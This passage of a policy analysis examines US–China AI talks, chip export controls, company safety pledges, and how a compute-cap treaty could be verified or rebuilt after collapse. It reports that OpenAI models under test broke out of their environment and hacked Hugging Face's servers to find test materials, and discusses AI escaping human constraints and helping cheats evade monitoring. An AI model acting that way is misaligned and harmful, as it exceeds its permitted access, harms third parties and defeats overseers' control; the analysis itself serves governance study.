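Most limits on frontier AI depend on the United States and China, so contacts between the two matter more than the summits. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The second round of talks never took place after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

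The Lima statement is the closest thing the two countries have to a shared rule about AI. It remained in place after the talks ended, and neither government is known to have renounced it. But it constrains them little, because neither appeared to want to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and neither can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

Contacts resumed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Part of the reason was Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company had released only to selected users. Lizzi Lee writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype, then began to worry that American firms would keep such tools from China while Chinese networks remained exposed to them.

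The two governments described the outcomes of their meetings differently each time.

| Meeting | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | The leaders "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" (Trump) | Agreed "to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (foreign ministry) |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "communication channel for SI incidents", with the next exchange "by November 2026" (White House) | A "communication channel for AI incidents", with the next exchange "in November 2026" (State Council) |
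| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Bessent) | The two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Xi) |

In May, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China would draw up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. This goal is an easy place to start because it restricts neither government. He also said there would probably be no discussions if China were ahead in AI, and that America would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China probably did not understand the project that way.

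On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The proposal left out controls on chip exports, which Xi badly wanted to loosen (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It came 28 months after the Geneva talks, and a different part of each government was now in charge. Including AI in the trade consultations gives both sides a reason to keep meeting, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months.

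Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both versions, explains that the American text uses "super intelligence", or "SI", because it is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. The term therefore does not refer only to future systems that surpass humans. More importantly, neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report, or what a report would contain.

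Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

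The most ambitious claim came after the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, the day of the three-power declaration on nuclear risks. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describe two different rules. The first, quoted in the table, covers any military decision. The second covers only the launch of a "major military operation", and an officer might satisfy it by approving an AI's plan without reading it.

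The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions, and it presents human control as something the two countries should work towards, not something they agreed. The account is only a summary, so the leaders may well have discussed the subject. But only one side has described an agreement, and Udinmwen found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither had explained how it would work. If an American or Chinese drone chose its own targets next year, it would be hard to say whether either country had broken a promise.

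The lapse of 2025 was therefore an interruption of talks, like the Soviet walkout of 1983.

### Controls on AI chips

The strictest rules affecting frontier AI are American export controls, which have barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. They carry legal penalties and affect what Chinese companies can build, but China never consented to them. They resemble CoCom's embargo on the Soviet bloc, except that the United States decides most of the terms alone.

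The United States has often changed its rules on exporting AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped it that May, two days before companies had to comply. In January 2026 a new regulation allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, to China, provided that the chips pass through the United States for testing and the US government receives a share of the revenue. By the Beijing summit, the United States had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, or about 750,000 in total. Nvidia had not delivered any, partly because the Chinese government feared tampering and did not want to depend on American suppliers.

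Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could license and that China had placed few orders. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

None of this is a collapse, because the United States has loosened a restriction on its own exporters and can tighten it again without other countries' consent. Ending the controls entirely would be more like lifting a sanction than ending an arms treaty, since it would free China from a limit it had always opposed.

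### Britain's Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that countries should agree on one principle: that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact", which would call for human intervention, incident reports and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Burnham has put international agreement ahead of a British AI law, so Britain would be asking other countries to accept principles it has not yet put into a dedicated law of its own.

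Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which gives it an advantage over the network of institutes. Xi has already endorsed the central principle in nearly the same words. Trump is harder to persuade. He told reporters and Xi in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, and before the September summit he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". A compact vague enough for him to sign might add little to the New Delhi declaration.

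### Promises by companies

Since governments have set few limits, companies have written some of their own. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can relax them without breaking the promise.

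In 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world might be no safer if it paused while less careful developers continued. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay mainly if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Google had also retreated a year earlier, when it dropped the pledge in its AI principles not to build AI for weapons.

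Anthropic's change is the nearest thing to a collapse in frontier AI, since it removed a real limit on building models. An important difference from the 23 cases is that Anthropic's rivals had never matched its promise, so its withdrawal released nobody else. The nuclear test moratorium, for example, rested on matching promises. In prisoner's dilemma terms, Anthropic withdrew an offer to take the sucker's payoff, which goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects. Critics can still fairly say that the company gave up the promise in the circumstances where it mattered most.

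OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again, but nobody outside the company can make it do so.

### Rules that broke, or rules never made?

For states, frontier AI is a case of rules never made. That weakens the comparison with rebuilt regimes in two ways.

The first is that the members of the 23 regimes had shown that terms acceptable to all of them existed, and nobody has shown this for limits on frontier AI. The United States may expect to win a race and prefer that to any limit China would sign. The share of the 23 that came back therefore probably overstates the chance of an AI agreement.

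The second is that rebuilders had something to reuse, as the negotiators of New START did with START I. AI negotiators would have no old text, no agreed way to count models or computing power, and no officials who have inspected a rival's data centre. The institutes' shared testing methods are a start, but China has had no part in them.

No state has yet cheated on an AI treaty or walked out of one, so starting from nothing means there is no specific grievance to settle first. This advantage is small, because Chinese negotiators can still look at the US withdrawal from the Iran deal and draw conclusions about how long the United States keeps its agreements.

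Negotiations that failed before any limits existed are better precedents. The ozone talks of 1985 and the missile talks of 1983 later led to treaties, but the great powers never agreed on limits for armies and air forces between the world wars.

The six conditions are still worth applying to AI, because most concern what states would gain and could verify when signing, whether or not they had signed anything before. The exception is staff, which concerns what survived from an earlier regime. If the United States and China ever agreed to a limit that later collapsed, the record of the 23 cases would apply to them directly.

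## Does frontier AI meet the conditions for rebuilding?

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI and the agreement then collapsed, on present evidence it would be harder to rebuild than most of the 23 regimes compared earlier. AI meets two of the six conditions, Few and Staff, but these barely distinguished the regimes that were rebuilt from those that were not. Cost and Terms distinguished them best, and it is uncertain whether AI meets either.

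| Condition | Verdict | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Uncertain | Both governments talk of shared dangers | Both still act as if racing pays |
| Few | Met for now | Two countries train nearly all the leading models | Anyone can download models not far behind |
| Check | Mostly unmet | Chips and large data centres are traceable | Smaller sites can hide, and inspection exposes secrets |
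| Terms | Uncertain | Each side has things the other wants | Nobody has proposed a limit both might sign |
| Staff | Met | Researchers from both countries already work together | Their knowledge dates quickly |
| Reversal | Mostly unmet | States can switch off chips | They cannot recall a published model |

### Does either side expect to lose from a race?

Chinese publications have become more open about the danger. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance in which Qing Yuan (2026) warns that the most capable models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay says that in an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and threaten human survival, and that no country could contain such risks alone. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs,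 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on the subject in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of these risks before American researchers' warnings drew attention in China in September.

On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". They had discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

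But recognising a danger does not mean preferring a limit to a race. Qing Yuan does not call for slowing down. The essay asks governments to leave industry room to experiment, and it blames unilateral export controls for destroying trust between the great powers. Some readers think it expresses the journal's view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Lizzi Lee wrote in DigiChina's forum in May that Beijing worries about AI agents but also sees them as a chance to leapfrog its rivals.

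American conduct supports the same conclusion. The United States tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. In September Trump said, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. A paper from Chatham House, the British think tank, argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on companies it could regulate on its own.

A government can believe the *Qiushi* essay and still conclude that it should develop advanced AI first. That belief would also make it less patient, since a threat to end cooperation later matters less to a government that might win decisively. In the rebuilt regimes, the better evidence came from what governments said privately or gave up in practice, such as Gorbachev's warning to the Politburo and Canada's closure of its coho fishery. Neither Washington nor Beijing has made a comparable statement or sacrifice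 over AI.

We would learn more from how the agreement ended. If one country left to build the model the agreement banned, the Cost condition would have failed, as it did when the United States left the ABM Treaty. If the agreement expired while both sides argued over its renewal, they might still want it.

### Who would have to agree?

American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the most capable models, so a limit on training needs both governments and few others. Tracking chips would also require help from Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors; the Netherlands, whose company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them; and South Korea, which has two of the three makers of the special memory they need. Including Taiwan in a treaty would be difficult because China does not recognise its government and would not sign alongside it, but TSMC could cooperate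 under some other arrangement.

The companies can play a decisive role only if their governments allow it. On 29 September the White House obtained a voluntary safety commitment from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Either government could turn such commitments into law.

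Open-weight models are a more serious obstacle. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. Three leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights in full. One of these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came out in July 2026 and ranked fourth of 189 in one evaluation, according to Zhou Li (2026), writing for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club. Another, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. One test does not show that the two models are equal, but GLM-5.3 has strong hacking skills. The US Treasury secretary has proposed keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, but they can download GLM-5.3.

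China would have reasons to refuse a ban on publishing weights. Zhou puts the price of using China's open-weight models at a fraction of what comparable closed American ones cost, sometimes less than a tenth, and low prices win customers abroad. There is also a security argument for open weights. After OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his staff defend themselves. Roytburg reports that they used an open Chinese model instead. Meta, an American company, also has an interest in publishing weights, since it released an open-weight version of its best model in August.

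Even after a model is published, training its successor still takes thousands of chips. The Few condition therefore holds for limits on training but fails for limits on use. After a collapse, each new open release would add to the models that a new agreement could not control.

### What could inspectors verify?

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement focus on chips, which are physical, expensive and made by few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and divides the work of checking into three tasks.

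- **Watching known chips.** Chips would sit in registered data centres, where inspectors, sealed cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would show what they were doing. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If doubts remained, they could cut the power.
- **Tracking new chips.** Because so few factories make them, inspectors could follow each chip from production to installation, or halt production altogether.
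- **Finding hidden chips.** This is the weak point, because inspectors would have to find sites that nobody had declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of a site in H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a supermarket or hospital. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. One program for recognising data centres identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

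These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is trying to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Sales records help with detection. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and others could probably trace much of the remainder. Roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

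Whether a hidden site matters depends on the agreement's limit. Four of the eight proposals cap the total number of calculations used to train a model, one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. As a rough illustration, suppose each hidden chip performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second and a third of those calculations count towards training.

| Cap on training calculations | Time for 10,000 hidden chips to reach it | Time for 100,000 |
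|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3.5 days | 8 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 35 days | 3.5 days |
| 10²⁷ | 9.5 years | 11 months |

A cap of 10²⁷ is therefore fairly safe against a hidden site of the smaller size, but a cap of 10²⁴ is not. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the lowest cap and would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s, which is about 1/600 the size of a site that satellites can reliably spot. It therefore has to rely on tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025) recommend this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* because they expect rogue data centres to be hard to find.

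A high cap does not stay safe, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations. The cap would have to fall over time, towards sizes that inspectors cannot detect. Scher and Thiergart also warn that very capable AI might help a cheat defeat the monitoring.

A collapse would also undo much of the inspectors' work. If they track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. If tracking stopped, inspectors under a successor agreement would have to search for the chips made since. If the total stock doubled every six months, as Gan assumes in the model of a pause described earlier, it would be about 14 times larger 23 months after the collapse, and 93 per cent of it would be new. Manufacturers' records would cover some of these chips, but a state preparing to cheat would have had almost two years to obtain chips that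 the records miss.

### What would inspection give away?

Counting chips reveals roughly how much computing power a country has, which is sensitive, but Washington and Beijing already estimate it. Inspecting a training run could reveal methods that a rival would copy, and Chatham House says China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes.

A recent assessment shows that sharing evidence can be difficult even when nobody is hostile. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an independent American organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data on its training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it found most informative.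 Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers.

Pessimists can reasonably point out that a company that invited METR to inspect it still would not let competitors read the evidence, and a Chinese laboratory is unlikely to do more for American inspectors. But METR did see the evidence, and it published a verdict without disclosing it. Coe and Vaynman's ideal inspection works the same way, revealing whether a state complies and little else. Two rival states would need an inspectorate that both trusted to see everything and leak nothing, and no such body exists for AI.

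Less intrusive methods may be enough for some rules. Scher and colleagues suggest restricting the speed of the connections between chips, because training a large model requires far more communication between them than answering users' questions. Inspectors could then check cables and network traffic without reading anyone's code. They could also monitor a site's power use and heat from outside.

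Nobody has tried any of this between governments. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out how the United States and China would check each other, and do not assess legal or commercial objections. A limit on very large data centres might meet the Check condition if both sides wanted one, but a limit on research methods, or on what a laboratory does with a modest number of chips, does not meet it now.

### What could the two sides trade?

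China wants easier access to American chips, and the United States wants a steady supply of Chinese rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. BigGo Finance reports that at Shenzhen the leaders also discussed about $60 billion in tariff cuts and agreed to maintain a trade truce that expires in January 2027. So each side has plenty to offer in exchange for the other's consent. But a dispute over one item could hold up the rest, as a dispute over submarines once held up a ban on poison gas.

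Chips are an unusual side payment because they increase the AI capability the agreement is meant to limit. An American president who sold China chips to secure its signature could not get them back if the agreement collapsed. One solution would be to sell them only for use in monitored data centres, so that China accepted inspection along with the chips. But China already hesitates to buy American chips, partly because it suspects tampering, and monitoring would make it warier.

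Agreeing on the level of the cap is harder. If American models are ahead, a treaty freezing both countries at their current levels would lock in China's inferiority. Japan refused such terms in 1936, and China refuses them for nuclear weapons. An equal cap above the present frontier would let China catch up, but American officials have said they value their lead. Zhou sees the gap narrowing. If it closes, equal limits might become easier to accept, as they did for the two nuclear superpowers once neither was far ahead.

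Most current proposals don't address this question. Qing Yuan would build trust by starting with uncontroversial projects such as weather warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Paul Triolo suggested in the DigiChina forum that Washington consider sharing AI tools for defending networks with China. Either might lead to further cooperation, but neither limits anyone's models.

A successor would also have to remove the cause of the collapse, and good drafting could reduce the most likely causes. If the cap became obsolete as methods improved, the parties could copy the ozone treaty's rule for tightening limits without a new ratification. If one side suspected cheating, they could agree in advance to short-notice inspections. Drafting would help much less if the regime collapsed because a government had decided it could win.

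### Who would still be there after a breakdown?

Expert contacts would probably survive a collapse. Singapore held its second international exchange on AI safety research in May 2026, and the resulting report, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus* (2026), lists contributors from Huawei, Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Japan's AI safety institute. The UN's scientific panel and the network of testing institutes do not depend on an American–Chinese treaty either, although China is outside the network.

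If the agreement had created its own inspectorate, the inspectors would know how to count chips and examine a data centre, which no official can yet do in a rival's country. That knowledge would become outdated faster than arms inspectors' skills. Warheads looked much the same in 2011 as in 2009, but tests of AI models go out of date within months, and METR's evaluators already find the newest models harder to measure.

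Staff is therefore met, but it promises little, since experts survived most of the collapses that no successor followed.

### What could states not undo?

States could reverse part of the damage from a collapse, because they can switch off data centres and inspectors can confirm that a site is no longer drawing power. Nobody can withdraw a published or stolen model and confirm that no copies remain. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Zhou. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single ordinary hard drive, so a government that promised to delete them could not prove that it had kept no copy. Research findings are just as hard to give up. Iran's experience of enriching uranium was the only clear example of irreversible harm among the 23 collapses, but such harm would be normal for AI.

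Rapid AI progress makes a long gap worse. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The gap between the end of the nuclear test moratorium and the test ban was 23 months, one of the shorter gaps in arms control. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.4 times in 23 months, a roughly 84-fold increase.

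This is arithmetic, not a forecast, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time. The other two rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

| Doubling time | Doublings in 23 months | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 6.4 | 84-fold |
| 131 days (trend since 2023, as of January 2026) | 5.4 | 41-fold |
| 197 days (whole series, as of January 2026) | 3.6 | 12-fold |

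ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation. But a 10 per cent error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the 84-fold figure anywhere from 56 to 137. The horizons themselves are less certain than the trend, and a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

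An 84-fold longer horizon also does not mean that a model is 84 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship was steadier above 30 minutes, so this objection matters less for today's models, whose horizons are already longer than that.

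Even the change in the lowest row would be large for a period of under two years. A treaty text agreed before the collapse would describe models that no longer mattered, whereas American negotiators in 1963 could still work from a 1962 draft. Shorter gaps would do less harm. The four-month gap before New START, for example, would allow about one doubling.

### Would an accident bring states back?

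Some writers expect a serious accident to prompt the rebuilding that warnings have not. They can point to the gas attacks of the First World War and the Cuban missile crisis, the two emergencies among the 23 cases that plausibly helped produce a successor regime. AI has already had a smaller incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could exploit security flaws. It had loosened their safeguards but barred them from the internet. The models broke out of the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test materials, and broke into its servers to look for them.

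In the Korea Times column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cites this and similar incidents to argue that the two countries should slow the race and let companies and researchers share safety information directly. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model had helped to start official talks in May. Frightening events therefore seem to get the two governments talking, but they have not yet led to limits on either one.

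Fear can also lead governments to blame each other. Writing on *Qiushi*'s website on 24 July, Zhong Yan (2026) blamed the Hugging Face incident on lax American regulation and treated it as a reason to govern AI faster, not to stop developing it. If a Chinese model caused the next accident, American officials could easily blame Chinese regulation in the same way. An accident that looked like an attack would be worse, because a government that found a rival's AI in its power grid might not believe it got there by accident. OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in within days, but a military laboratory might never disclose one.

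The opposing camp expects a race with no second chance. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research, and it found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. He thinks an outcome that fast would probably kill everyone, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or the companies could stop. On this view, a small accident would not persuade governments, and one large enough to persuade them might leave nobody able to negotiate.

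The missile crisis was a near miss, so leaders could learn from it without a disaster. The test ban still took another ten months, even though American officials had already prepared a proposal. At METR's latest pace, the time horizon would grow about sevenfold in that time. An accident is therefore more likely to help if a draft agreement and tested inspection methods already exist when it happens.

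Much of the disagreement is over whether AI can keep speeding up its own development without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's evidence makes full automation of AI research seem much closer. He is less sure that an intelligence explosion would follow, because laboratories might still run short of computing power for experiments. If they do, limits on chips would still slow AI development after automation, and states that let an agreement collapse could later restore a limit they could verify. If a small, hidden group of chips is enough to sustain the speedup, states could not verify a successor agreement by counting chips.
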